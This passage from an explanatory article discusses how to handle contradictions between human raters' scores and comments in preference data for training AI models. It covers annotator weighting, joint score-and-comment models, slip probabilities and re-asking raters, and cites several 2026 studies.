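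The algorithm assumes that every pair has one true preference. Someone who always prefers short answers, in a group that mostly likes detail, will often vote against the algorithm's estimate of that preference. The algorithm will rate them as unreliable and give their votes less weight, even if they are consistent. In the researchers' examples, factual questions get high weights, while creative writing and personal advice get low ones. A policy trained this way learns least from the prompts where taste matters most, which are also where comments might be most useful.

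### Modelling the score and the comment together

The same algorithm could treat the score and the comment as two annotators, but it couldn't learn from them alone that scores are right 80% of the time and comments 70%. If each is either favourable or unfavourable, the frequencies of the four combinations give only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of good outputs, and the accuracy of each source on good and on bad outputs. A second person's score would fix this in principle, because three sources give seven numbers for seven unknowns. A sample of outputs checked by experts would also fix it.

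A fuller model would let the score and the comment measure different things:

$$P(s, c \mid x, y) = P\Big(s \,\Big|\, \sum_k w_k q_k\Big)\; P(c \mid q_1, \dots, q_n)$$

The score $s$ depends on the weighted sum of the answer's qualities, while the comment $c$ depends on the qualities and on what people tend to mention. Training can then account for "5 out of 5, too long" by treating the answer as low in brevity and giving brevity a small weight in the score.

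The model can also allow for slips. Suppose 2% of scores are random clicks, spread evenly over five points, and that without a slip this reader would have given this answer a 5 only 1% of the time. The probability that the 5 was a slip is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.29$$

so the model would discount the score without discarding it.

This approach keeps the most information, but PRISM's six conversations per person were far too few to estimate individual weights. A model with a separate weight for every person can also fit almost any mistake as if it were an unusual taste.

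*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses part of this idea. People compare two recordings of a robot on qualities they name themselves, such as speed or safety, and a single reward model takes the name of the quality as an input. One recording can therefore be better for speed and worse for safety without contradiction. But the method replaces the overall preference with these separate ones instead of modelling both, so people don't directly show how they would trade speed against safety.

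In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) avoid contradictions by calculating the score from the comment. A person or a language model writes down what an output lacks. A program then turns the output and the comment into vectors, and the rating is their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. This produced fewer ties than ordinary ratings, and a developer who doubts a number can read the comment behind it. The drawback is that the person no longer gives an independent overall judgement, so a reader who notices a missing detail but doesn't care about it can't use the score to show that.

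### Asking the person again

Asking the person to rate the output again costs more per item than the other treatments, but it adds new evidence. In the example with a 63% chance that the output is good, suppose the second score is also right 80% of the time. If that score is favourable, the chance rises to 87%, and if not, it falls to 30%. These figures assume that the second score is independent of the first. Someone who remembers their first score, or still believes the same false claim, adds less new evidence.

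Asking another person avoids the problem of memory but brings in that person's taste. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim and Weibel (2026) had people judge the same content as text and as speech. Averaging the text judgements of about nine raters gave a reliability of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. The standard formula for averages implies a reliability of about 0.24 for one rater and 0.39 for two, so one extra rater often won't settle a contradiction. Judgements of the text and the speech agreed hardly more than chance, which is a reason to repeat the question in its original form.

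A follow-up such as "Did you really mean 5?" invites people to defend or withdraw the score. Showing them the answer again without the earlier score is a better way to check for a slip. The developer can also ask separately about the answer as a whole and about its length, to find out whether the score and the comment were about different things. Asking for a rating of a shortened version tests whether length was the real reason.

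A developer doesn't have to do this for every contradiction. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small set of items. With a random sample of 200 contradictions, the developer could estimate the share of slips to within about 7 percentage points. If slips are common, the developer would lose little by dropping or down-weighting the remaining contradictions. But if most people stand by both the score and the comment, deleting them would discard real opinions.
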